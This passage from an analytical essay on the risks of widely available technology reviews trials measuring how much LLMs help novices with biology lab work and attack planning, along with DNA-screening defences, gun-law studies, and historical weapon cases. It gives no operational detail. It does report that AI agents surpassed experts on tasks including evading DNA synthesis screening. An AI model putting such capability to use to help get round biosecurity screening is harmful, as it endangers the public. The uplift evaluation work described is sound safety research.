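The best evidence about biology comes from a randomized trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the classifiers can't explain a poor result.

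The participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main question, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three core tasks.

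| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | |
| Success at a typical task, estimated afterwards from all the data | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The two intervals end at the same number by coincidence. The first comes from counting the nine people who finished. The second comes from a statistical model the researchers built after seeing how few people had finished, which combines all five tasks.

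Only nine people in this trial finished, which is far too few to show that AI doesn't help. If two more AI users had finished, the AI group would have been ahead. For the researchers' test to show a statistically significant benefit, about 13 of the 77 AI users would have had to finish, roughly two and a half times the control group's rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the control group's actual rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

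The estimate of 1.42 uses more of the data, but its interval still includes a moderate loss and a large gain. The researchers' model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all with a typical task.

The trial is better at ruling out very large effects. In the earlier illustration, attackers with a 1% chance of success and defences that stopped 90% of them led to 0.5 catastrophes a year. Multiplying *s* by 1.42 raises this to 0.71, and the ends of the interval give 0.37 and 1.31. The effect of AI on *s* is uncertain by a factor of about 3.5, whereas stronger defences changed the number of catastrophes by a factor of a hundred. The trial gives no evidence about *d* or the number of willing attackers.

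This calculation carries over only the ratio. The 6.6% isn't an estimate of *s*, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, join the tasks into one project or release anything, as an attacker would have to.

The ratio for a single task also doesn't reliably show how much AI helps with several tasks together. In the researchers' own model, AI multiplies the chance of completing all three tasks by only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The figure would be 2.9 if AI multiplied the chance of success at each task by 1.42 and the tasks were independent.

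Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI succeeded in growing their cells about six days sooner than those without it. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. However, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users came to think less of AI's help, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

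Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, though the models could have examined one. But people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

### Trials of planning and computer work

AI has helped novices more when the work is done on a computer ("in silico"). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use AI got over 17% of biology problems right, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is a large effect. The study and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) both describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of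 being wrong. On one set of long-form virology questions, the AI users did no better than the novices with only the internet.

Amazon later ran a controlled study that involved no laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had people with a little scientific education write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with AI. Some of the plans written with AI contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks.

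Gupta and colleagues measured two kinds of help. They tested whether AI helps people write a plan from scratch by comparing people who used it from the start with people who had only public tools. They tested whether AI improves an existing plan by having people write one without AI and revise it with AI on a second day. This second test had no control group revising without AI, so some of the improvement might have come just from having another day to think.

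Each of these studies compares a particular model with a particular alternative for a particular group of people, so none of them measures "the uplift from AI" in general. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends including the model, the alternative and the group in the claim. For the laboratory trial, the claim would be about the effect of mid-2025 models, compared with the internet alone, on how many novices complete three laboratory tasks in eight weeks. This wording makes clear that the claim doesn't cover experts or later models.

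### Tacit knowledge

A common explanation for why AI helps so much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn only by practice and can't easily put into words. People can't learn to ride a bicycle just by reading about it, for example. If making a pathogen takes this kind of skill, a chatbot can give everyone the written instructions without giving many people the ability to make one.

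Peppin and colleagues make the sceptical case. They describe an attack as a chain that starts with an intention and ends with a release, and information matters mostly near the beginning. Later stages require equipment, materials and trained people, and some estimates they cite put the number of people with the necessary skills and access at only 30,000 worldwide. They found that no study with an internet control group had shown a statistically significant uplift. The largest was an OpenAI study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates. (Their review dates from 2024, before the laboratory trial.)

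In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) deny that tacit knowledge is the barrier. They point to people who did complex technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist who made explosives in 2011. They also argue that researchers have already written down much of the laboratory skill that is supposed to be tacit. In their assessment, three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

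The laboratory trial partly supports Brent and McKelvey. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group managed it using websites and videos. The trial fits less well with Brent and McKelvey's claim that the 2024 models gave accurate guidance, because the newer models it tested often gave participants wrong answers. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would quickly produce answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

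*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and the research organization RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently incorrect. A lack of practical skill therefore can't have been the only obstacle. This undermines the most reassuring reading of the trial, because better models can fix wrong advice, whereas practical skill is slow to acquire however good the models get.

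Experienced scientists disagree about how much skill someone with access still needs. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, someone also has to know why a delicate experiment failed and how to correct it, which textbooks alone can't teach. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. It says the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and warns biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience. That experience is a reason to take the claim seriously, but it doesn't show how often beginners succeed.

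SecureBio has also written a test of how well people and models troubleshoot virology experiments. Hindustan Times reports average scores of 22% for leading virologists, 28% for novices with AI, and 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to Transformer that people may call this knowledge "tacit" only because nobody can hold so many separate facts in their head without years of experience. But the novices with AI scored only about half as well as the models alone, perhaps because beginners don't know which question to ask or don't recognize a good answer when they get one.

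The chain that Peppin and colleagues describe shows what different kinds of help would do to *s*. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with an independent 50% chance of success:

*s* = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

If AI makes one stage certain to succeed, *s* doubles to about 6%. If it raises all five stages from 50% to 60%, *s* becomes about 8%. But if one stage has only a 1% chance and AI can't help with it, *s* stays at or below 1% however good the advice on the other four. A test of one stage, or of general knowledge of biology, therefore isn't enough to determine *s*.

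Aum Shinrikyo made its nerve gas but went wrong at a late stage. David Manheim told Transformer that its members didn't work out where and how to release it. Götting notes that researchers understand this operational side less well than the laboratory work, and most AI evaluations test only the laboratory work.

Uplift can also increase the number of people who have any chance of succeeding. The airline pilots' rate was 0.83 attempts per million people a year. If 30,000 people could carry out a biological attack and had the same rate, there would be one attempt about every 40 years. If AI raised the number of capable people to 3 million, there would be about five attempts every two years. This change would barely show in an average over novices, because it would affect only about 3 million people out of 5 billion.

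### Testing defences

Defences are harder to test than attackers' skills, because they include everyone from the police to the people who make vaccines. Researchers can test some parts separately. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and AI companies have tested whether their models could help someone evade these checks. Transformer reports that in early 2026, none of the models Anthropic tested could reliably design DNA that both worked and evaded screening. By September, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reported that AI agents had done better than the median expert on tasks that included evading screening.

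A good test result is of limited use if the defence is optional. When Transformer wrote, American law didn't require anyone to screen DNA orders. If nine suppliers out of ten stop 99% of dangerous orders and the tenth stops none, the average is 89%. That average is right only for attackers who choose suppliers at random, and an attacker who can find the tenth supplier faces a *d* of zero at that stage.

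Götting therefore recommends several imperfect layers of defence. If three layers each stop 80% of attacks independently, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, get through, so together they stop 99.2%. To reach the 99.998% from the earlier calculation, a government would need seven such layers. This only works if the layers have different weaknesses, since checks that all use the same list of dangerous sequences would all miss any sequence not on it.

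### How the balance changes with investment

Universal access gives better tools to attackers and defenders alike. The offence-defence balance is how easy attack is relative to protection when both sides have the technology. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) argues that in some conflicts, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a small army has to leave gaps in a long border, and even a small invading force can get through one. When both armies are large enough, the defender can guard the whole border.

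Software flaws can work the same way. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss. On average, there are 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) of these.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that attackers find | Flaws that attackers can use |
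|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

Someone who watched *p* rise from 10% to 50% would conclude that better tools help attackers, and someone who watched it rise from 50% to 99% would conclude the opposite. Past experience with weaker tools can therefore mislead both optimists and pessimists.

The calculation assumes that repairs reach every computer at once, but a computer whose owner never installs updates remains vulnerable to all 99 flaws in the last row. New software also brings new flaws, so the total doesn't stay at 100. Pathogens are harder to defend against, because nobody can send a repair to every human body overnight.

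Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low. They explicitly assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. The first assumption now depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, since anyone can use an open-weight model without a company monitoring them. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind.

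Whether that is long enough depends on how fast people repair their systems. Suppose defenders use a closed model to find a flaw and publish a fix immediately, and half of the remaining owners install it every two months. After four months, 25% of computers still have the flaw, and after seven months about 9% do. An attacker who has to wait for an open-weight model would therefore find almost three times as many targets if the wait were four months rather than seven.

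However, attackers don't always have to wait, because they can use closed models too. The company that runs such a model may not notice, since honest defenders also look for flaws. The defenders' lead is real only if companies can tell attackers from defenders or give defenders the model first.

### Results that arrive too late

The lag also affects how long a trial in biology stays useful. Hong and colleagues began their trial on 26 June 2025 and published it on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months later. If the lag is four to seven months and applies to biology, then by the time the paper came out, open-weight models had caught up with the closed models that the participants had started with.

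The trial was already becoming outdated before it ended. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was running, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. Participants got two new models partway through, but one arrived only four days before the end. Since then, Rodriguez and colleagues have found that 2026 models give correct advice where the mid-2025 models recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial showing whether novices succeed more often with the better advice.

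The trial is still useful because it measured what novices can do without AI. This baseline changes much more slowly than the models, and experts had disagreed about it. If 20% of novices completed the core tasks with a newer model, researchers could compare that with the 6.6% who did so with the internet alone.

In the METR post, a researcher who helped run the trial proposes holding one every six months, alongside quicker tests of each new model. The first trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a large written test of biology. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. That is possible with a closed model, but nobody can take back the copies of an open-weight model. A trial can inform the decision to release an open-weight model only if it tests closed models of similar ability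 first. An eight-week trial that began on the day such a closed model came out would leave two to five months to analyse the results before open-weight models caught up.

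## Learning from technologies that did become widely available

Technologies that have already spread provide the best evidence of what millions of people will do with a new one over thirty years, after criminals, police and legislators have had time to respond. An eight-week trial can show only what volunteers manage to do with it.

### Choosing the cases

Anyone who picks historical cases after looking at how they turned out can support either side, citing machine guns against universal access or the printing press in favour of it. It is safer to choose cases by how the technology worked and who could get it, and to define the baseline and the harm before looking up the outcome. The cases should also include technologies that spread without much trouble. A list of inventions that terrorists adopted can show how they adopt inventions but not how often, because it leaves out the ones they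 ignored.

The choice of reference class can reverse the answer even when the data are fairly good. *Firearms and Violence* (2005), a review by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, reports that places within the United States with more guns tend to have more suicides but not more homicides. Countries with more guns tend to have more homicides but hardly any more suicides. The committee didn't accept either pattern as proof that guns cause the deaths, since people may, for example, own guns because they already expect to be attacked.

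A change in the law is a better test, because researchers can compare crime before and after it, and with crime in places that kept the old law. American states have made dozens of such changes by passing right-to-carry (or "shall-issue") laws, which require the authorities to give a concealed-handgun permit to anyone who meets set requirements. Officials in other states could refuse a permit to someone who had no particular need for a gun.

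### Lott and Mustard's finding

Reasoning alone can't determine the effect of these laws. Criminals may attack less often if any victim might be armed, but they may also start carrying guns themselves, and an argument between two armed people can turn into a shooting.

In *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns* (1997), the economists Lott and Mustard analysed crime in US counties from 1977 to 1992 and concluded that right-to-carry laws deter violent crime. They estimated that if the remaining states had adopted these laws in 1992, the country would have had about 1,500 fewer murders, 4,000 fewer rapes and 60,000 fewer aggravated assaults a year. Some criminals seemed to switch to property crimes that didn't involve meeting the victim.

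The simplest version of their model is

ln(crime rate) = county's usual level + national change that year + controls + *δ* × law

"Law" is 1 in years when the county's state has a right-to-carry law and 0 otherwise. The controls are other things that might affect crime, such as income, arrest rates and the age of the population. If *δ* is −0.05, crime is about 5% lower with the law than the model predicts without it. Lott later updated these estimates to −4.9% for violent crime overall and −7.7% for murder.

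Some critics rejected the result because the drop in violence seemed too large for such a small increase in the number of people carrying guns. *Right-to-Carry Laws*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2005 review, dismisses that objection because nobody had established how large the effect could be. The critics' expectation was itself a hypothesis that needed testing.

### Why the result changed

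The committee reran Lott's model on corrected data, added the years up to 2000, and then left out the controls for income, arrests and population.

| Years | Controls | Violent crime | Murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1992, Lott's estimate | yes | −4.9% | −7.7% |
| 1977–1992, corrected data | yes | −1.8% | −9.0% |
| 1977–2000 | yes | +4.1% | −8.3% |
| 1977–1992, corrected data | no | −0.1% | −1.2% |
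| 1977–2000 | no | +12.9% | −2.0% |

Adding eight more years of data changed the estimated effect of right-to-carry laws from a fall in violent crime to a rise. Sixteen more states passed these laws in those years, but the national crime trend also reversed. Crime rose until 1992 and then fell. The rise was especially marked in big cities, and most of the states with big cities had no right-to-carry law at the time.

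A made-up case shows how this can make the law appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a rural state passes the law while crime is rising by 30% in urban states and 10% in rural ones. Crime in the rural state then falls by 15% relative to the urban states (1.10/1.30), which would be counted as an effect of the law. If another rural state passes the law at the peak, after which crime falls by 25% in urban states and 5% in rural ones, the law seems to raise crime by 27% (0.95/0.75). Control variables are meant to remove such differences, but they do so only if they capture whatever made the cities different.

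In Lott's second model, the law changes the yearly growth of crime rather than its level. The results from this model still supported him when the data ran up to 2000. But the committee found that the large drops in crime came about nine years after a law passed, which is a long time for criminals to take to respond. When the committee counted only the year of the law and the four years after it, the murder trend changed from a fall of 2.0% a year to a rise of 0.05% a year.

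The average also covers large differences between states. Black and Nagin, whose work the committee reviewed, estimated that murder fell by 28% in Florida and rose by 72% in West Virginia. Across all the adopting states it fell by 9%, but without Florida the fall was only 1% and statistically insignificant. Lott objected that they had used only large counties, which left them with a single county in West Virginia. That is a fair objection to the 72% estimate, but it doesn't explain why the overall estimate depended so heavily on Florida.

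Even the margin of error was in dispute. Lott's estimate of a 4.9% drop in violent crime is five standard errors from zero if each county counts as separate evidence. But states pass these laws, and only ten did so between 1977 and 1992. One adjustment for this makes the standard error five times as large, so the drop could easily be chance. The committee thought Lott's models, as written, didn't call for the adjustment.

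In *Statistical Issues in the Evaluation of the Effects of Right-to-Carry Laws*, an appendix to the review, the econometrician Horowitz (2005) explains why more tests could not settle the matter. The effect of a law is the difference between crime with it and crime without it in the same place and year, but researchers can observe only one of these. They estimate the other from places they consider comparable after controlling for the right variables. Checking whether those variables are the right ones would require the unobserved figure, so no test on the data can confirm them.

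Lott answered that he had used more control variables than anyone before him. Horowitz replied that a model can have too many. If the law leads more criminals to carry guns, and this raises the murder rate, a researcher who controls for how many criminals carry guns removes the effect they are looking for.

### The verdict of 2005 and the dissent

The committee concluded that the evidence did not establish the size of the effect or even its direction. Both sides could easily misread this conclusion about the evidence as a finding that the laws make no difference.

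One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented, but only about murder. According to the National Research Council's *Committee Response to Wilson's Dissent* (2005), he argued that virtually every estimate showed a substantial and statistically significant drop in murders. The other members replied that several estimates showed an increase, that many weren't statistically significant, and that Wilson had given no criterion for deciding which studies were right.

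The table gives Wilson some support, because the murder estimates with controls stay between −7.7% and −9.0% whichever years one uses. But those three estimates share most of their data and the same kind of controls, so if the controls were wrong, all three would be wrong. Without the controls, the drop nearly disappears.

### Synthetic controls

Twelve years later, Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017), in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*, estimated the missing figure differently. They used data up to 2014 from 33 states that adopted the laws between 1981 and 2007. For each one they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states whose crime had followed the same path before the law.

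Suppose a state had 500 violent crimes per 100,000 people when it adopted the law, and a weighted average of two other states' rates, 60% one and 40% the other, had matched its rate for years. Ten years later, the average is 400 and the state's rate is 456. The state's rate has fallen, but it is 14% higher than the estimated rate without the law.

Donohue and colleagues found that violent crime was on average 13–15% higher after ten years. The median among the 31 states with ten years of data was 12.3%, so the result isn't due to a few extreme states. They also ran the procedure on places without a new law to see how large a difference chance would produce, and rejected the hypothesis that the laws had no effect on violent crime. They also estimated increases in murder and property crime, but these were not statistically significant.

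They also worked out why Lott and Mustard's model gives a different answer. It includes 36 variables for the age, sex and race of the population, and many of these rise and fall almost exactly together, so their separate effects can't be estimated reliably. In one version, men aged 30–39 in one group seem to increase violent crime enormously, while women of the same age and group seem to reduce it by even more. Replacing the 36 variables with six changed the estimated effect of the laws on violent crime from a statistically insignificant −1.4% to a significant +10.0%.

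The other problem is the trend in crime before the laws were adopted. The comparison is valid only if crime in the adopting states would otherwise have moved in parallel with crime in the other states. In Lott and Mustard's model, violent crime in the adopting states was already falling relative to the others, by about five percentage points over the decade before adoption, and then rose by about six over the decade after. The averages before and after adoption are therefore nearly the same, so the model estimates almost no effect. Lott had once made the same point against Black and Nagin, about crime that rose before the laws and fell after them. In Donohue and colleagues' preferred model, violent crime in the adopting states stays flat relative to the others for eight years before the laws and then rises.

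The laws might increase crime by leading criminals to arm themselves too. Consistent with this, the share of robberies committed with a gun rose by 35% over ten years compared with the synthetic controls.

A synthetic control still can't rule out that something else changed in the adopting states at the same time. The states may also affect each other. Some guns stolen from permit holders end up in states with stricter laws, which would raise crime in the comparison states and make the estimated effect of the law too low. But readers can check how closely each synthetic control matched its state before the law.

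### RAND's reviews

The research organization RAND has been reviewing the studies of 18 kinds of gun policy since it published the first edition of *The Science of Gun Policy* (Morral, Ramchand and colleagues, 2018). RAND leaves out weak studies and rates how well the rest support each effect.

In April 2020, RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* rated the evidence that shall-issue laws increase violent crime as "limited", meaning that at least one sound study had found the effect and no equally good study contradicted it. It rated the evidence on homicide as "inconclusive". By the third edition of RAND's review, which *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) announced, the evidence that the laws increase firearm violence was rated "supportive", the highest rating. The economist Rosanna Smart, who works on the reviews, told Governing that this rating requires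 a relatively large number of studies with consistent and precise findings. She told Arnold Ventures that the rating applied to total homicides as well as firearm homicides.

RAND (2026), the last scheduled edition, covers 207 studies, compared with 67 in the first. It reports more confidence that laws requiring a permit to *buy* a gun may reduce homicides. According to We Are The Mighty, a website about military life, RAND found supportive evidence that shall-issue laws increase violent crime overall as well as homicides.

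Some researchers still disagree. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes court briefs in which Lott and the economist Carl Moody challenge Donohue's research and argue that the laws don't increase violent crime, a weaker claim than Lott made in 1997.

RAND gave its highest evidence rating to the opposite of Lott and Mustard's conclusion 26 years after their paper on right-to-carry laws, even though the question was about as easy to study as such questions get. It was precise, states changed their laws at different times, and the harm was common. By 2014, the states that had adopted the laws since 1977 had about 204 million people and 372 violent crimes per 100,000, or about 760,000 a year. If those crimes were independent events, chance would change the total by only about 0.1% from one year to the next. Researchers had enough crimes to count, but they didn't know how many there would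 have been without the laws.

The missing comparison makes any estimate for a new technology doubtful, and small numbers add to the doubt when the harm is rare. In 2005 a government would have been wrong to say that science had shown right-to-carry laws to be either safe or dangerous. But better methods and more years of data later narrowed the dispute. Even the highest rating covers only the harms, not how much the right to carry a gun is worth to the people who want it.

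### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Most technologies have no such studies, only histories. *Power to the People* (2020), by the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, is a history of how weapons reach violent groups. She distinguishes closed innovation, in which a state keeps a technology to itself, as with nuclear weapons, from open innovation, in which people can buy it, copy it and find new uses for it. She argues that violent groups rarely take up the most advanced weapons and prefer ones that are cheap, simple, and easy to carry and hide. Her two main historical examples are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle.

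Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. He had found that nitroglycerine, a liquid that killed many of the people who handled it, became much safer when a porous earth soaked it up. Miners and railway builders bought dynamite in large quantities. In February 1880, Russian revolutionaries set off dynamite beneath the tsar's dining room and killed 11 people. Over the following years, Irish republicans bombed London, and anarchists attacked cafés, theatres and politicians in several countries.

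Governments responded fairly quickly. Britain already licensed the manufacture and storage of explosives, and in April 1883 Parliament rushed through a law against possessing them for criminal purposes. The police set up specialized units.

In *Daggers, Rifles and Dynamite* (2004), the historian Richard Bach Jensen counts about 150 deaths from anarchist attacks between 1880 and 1914, or about four a year, including attacks with knives and pistols. He excludes Russia, where revolutionaries killed thousands of people after 1900. From these figures alone, it would be hard to argue that the world would have been better off without dynamite, especially since the alternative was liquid nitroglycerine. But the figures cover only part of the harm, because armies, criminals and other political movements used explosives too.

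The Kalashnikov began as a closed technology. The Soviet army adopted it in 1949, and Moscow later gave friendly governments the rifles and the right to make them. Factories have made perhaps 100 million, counting all variants. The rifle works when dirty, is quick to learn and lasts for decades, so rifles that one government gave another often ended up with rebels or smugglers. Cronin links its spread to the growing ability of insurgents to hold out against regular armies.

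The link between Kalashnikovs and insurgencies is hard to interpret because the rifle spread in the same decades in which colonial empires broke up and the superpowers paid for wars abroad, and because people buy more rifles when they expect a war. A correlation between the two therefore does not by itself show that the rifles caused the insurgencies, and the correlation between guns and homicides has the same weakness. The history does show that closed development gives no lasting protection if the state that controls a weapon later chooses to hand it out.

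Dynamite and rifles also posed different problems of control. A government could control much of the dynamite by licensing factories and shops, and each stick can be used only once. A rifle sold in 1970 may still be in use, so a government that tightens its rules today also has to deal with the rifles already in circulation.

### Nuclear weapons and war between states

Kenneth Waltz argued that states with nuclear weapons would deter each other from war. Robert Rauchhaus tested this in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) by comparing pairs of states year by year, controlling for other causes of war. Pairs were far less likely to fight a war if both states had nuclear weapons, but more likely to if only one did.

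Six years later, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), pointed out that the earlier estimate implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found no significant difference between these pairs and others in the likelihood of war. Pairs with one nuclear-armed state had more low-level conflicts but no more wars, apparently because states widen their interests after they get nuclear weapons.

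The figure of 2.7 million comes from a technical problem called separation. Rauchhaus's kind of model estimates how much nuclear weapons multiply the odds of war. In his data, no pair of nuclear states had fought a war, so a smaller multiplier always fits slightly better. The best fit is zero, which the software can approach but never reach, so it stops at a tiny number that means very little. The result is also fragile, because a widely used list of wars includes the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons.

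The absence of wars between nuclear-armed states may be only weak evidence that the weapons prevent war. Its strength depends on how often those states would have fought without them. Suppose, using invented figures, that pairs of nuclear-armed states have been observed for 1,000 pair-years, and that other pairs fight one war every 5,000 pair-years. If nuclear weapons made no difference, the expected number of wars among the nuclear pairs would be 0.2, and there would be an 82% chance of seeing none. But nuclear states are often rivals. If similar rivals without the weapons fought one war every 200 pair-years, the expected number would be five, and the chance of seeing none would be only 0.7%, so the absence of wars would be strong evidence that the weapons prevent them.

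The usual corrections for separation aren't neutral either. In the simplest case, a common one amounts to adding half a war and half a peaceful year to each group. If the other pairs had 20 wars in 100,000 pair-years, this correction would make the nuclear pairs' estimated odds of war 2.4 times higher than the others', although the nuclear pairs never fought. Carlisle Rainey used the same debate as an example in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2016) and showed that the answer depends on what the researcher assumes in advance about plausible effects.

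Bell and Miller's correction removes a reason for confidence in the nuclear peace, but it doesn't refute the idea. Someone who already believed Waltz's deduction can still believe it, though the 2.7 million figure no longer supports it.

### Transferring a case to a new technology

A historical case is useful only to the extent that the old technology resembles the new one. It helps to compare them on four properties before applying any figure from the old one to the new one.

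| | Handgun carrying | Dynamite | Kalashnikov | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive power per user | usually one or a few people | a room or a building | up to dozens of people | a city |
| Ease of use | little training | some skill with detonators | little training | a state programme |
| Speed of spread | decades, state by state | years, through trade | decades, through armies | nine states in about 80 years |
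| Time to build defences | police already existed | new laws and police units within about 20 years | armies still adapting | no reliable defence, so states rely on deterrence |

These properties correspond to parts of the earlier formula. Ease of use affects how many people have access in practice and how often their attempts work. Destructive power determines how much harm each successful attempt does. Speed and the time needed for defences have to be considered together, because the harm depends on how many people have the technology before the defences are ready.

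Suppose access to a technology grows steadily until *N* people have it, and useful defences take five years to develop. If the spread takes 20 years, a quarter of the *N* people have access when the defences arrive, and they have had 0.625*N* person-years of unprotected access. If the spread takes one year, the total is 4.5*N* person-years, about seven times as many. Dynamite needed factories, ships and shops to spread, whereas anyone with a fast connection can copy an open-weight model on the day of its release. Someone who argues from society's adaptation to dynamite therefore has to show that society could also adapt to a technology that spreads this quickly.

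The procedure is then as follows:

1. Describe the old technology and the new one on the four properties, and state the baseline for each.
2. Split the old record into parts, such as how many people tried to do harm, how many succeeded and how much damage each did.
3. Carry over only the parts that the differences leave alone.
4. Replace the others with evidence about the new technology, or with a range wide enough to reflect the lack of it.
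5. Repeat this with a case that turned out differently, and see whether the conclusion survives.

The number of people who tried to kill strangers with dynamite might be some guide to how many would try with a pathogen, but the four deaths a year are no guide to how many people a pathogen would kill. A bomb does about as much damage as its explosive allows, while a contagious disease spreads beyond its intended victims. Multiplying the dynamite deaths by how much more destructive a pathogen is would also not account for any change in who is willing to use the weapon.

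### From moderate access to universal access

Even the best study measures only the effects of access that people have already had. Right-to-carry laws changed who could carry a handgun in public in a country with about 300 million guns, and permit holders had to meet requirements. Donohue and colleagues' estimate of 13–15% applies to that change. The Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* warns that it may not hold even for the next step, permitless carry. Most earlier research combined shall-issue and permitless carry laws, so its findings have limited relevance to permitless carry alone.

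The last people to get access to a technology may be unlike the first, so the harm seen under limited access can be a poor guide to the harm under universal access. Suppose a country has 100 million adults. Among 98 million of them, one in 100,000 would commit a serious attack each year if they had a gun. Among the other 2 million, whom any check would exclude, one in 200 would. Giving guns to 10 million approved people would lead to 100 attacks a year, and a researcher who multiplied by ten would expect 1,000 under universal access. The actual figure would be 10,980, because the 2 million people previously excluded would commit 10,000 attacks.

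The error can also go the other way. If those 2 million people already have illegal guns, universal access adds much less. There might also be a threshold above which carrying guns deters crime. Donohue and colleagues cite a study that found victims did not defend themselves with a gun in 99.2% of violent crimes, so a criminal has little reason to expect armed resistance. If nearly everyone carried a gun, he would have to expect it every time, and he might give up mugging or he might shoot first, but we can't tell which from data collected at present rates of gun carrying.

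Nuclear weapons have the same problem on a larger scale. The nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, while the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. A study of nuclear pairs therefore covers at most 0.2% of the pairs that would exist if every UN member had nuclear weapons, and it doesn't cover individuals.

The way harm accumulates also matters. Each shooting adds to the total, so halving the number of shootings roughly halves the harm. A weapon that can end civilization does all its harm in a single use, so the outcome depends on whether anyone ever uses it successfully.

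Two technologies could each kill 10,000 people a year on average, one through thousands of small incidents and the other through a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing a billion people. After 50 years, the first would have killed about 500,000 people. Statisticians could debate whether a law had raised that number by 14%, and legislators could still repeal the law if they changed their minds. There is a 99.95% chance that the second would have killed nobody. If a law had raised its risk by 14%, the statistics would show no sign of this before the year in which a billion people died.

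## Reading a record in which the disaster has not happened

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. That is evidence against the highest estimates of the risk, but it can't settle whether the danger is small, as some people argue, or the world has been lucky, as others do.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening every year, independently of other years. The chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a long quiet run becomes, so we can look for the value of *p* at which the chance of the run falls to 5%:

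(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three sets the 95% upper bound on *p* at 3/*n*, because if *p* were any higher, *n* trials without the event would have had a chance of less than 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has operated on 100 people without a death may still be exposing each patient to a 3% risk.

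For the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, 3/80 is 3.75%, and solving the equation exactly gives 3.7% a year.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
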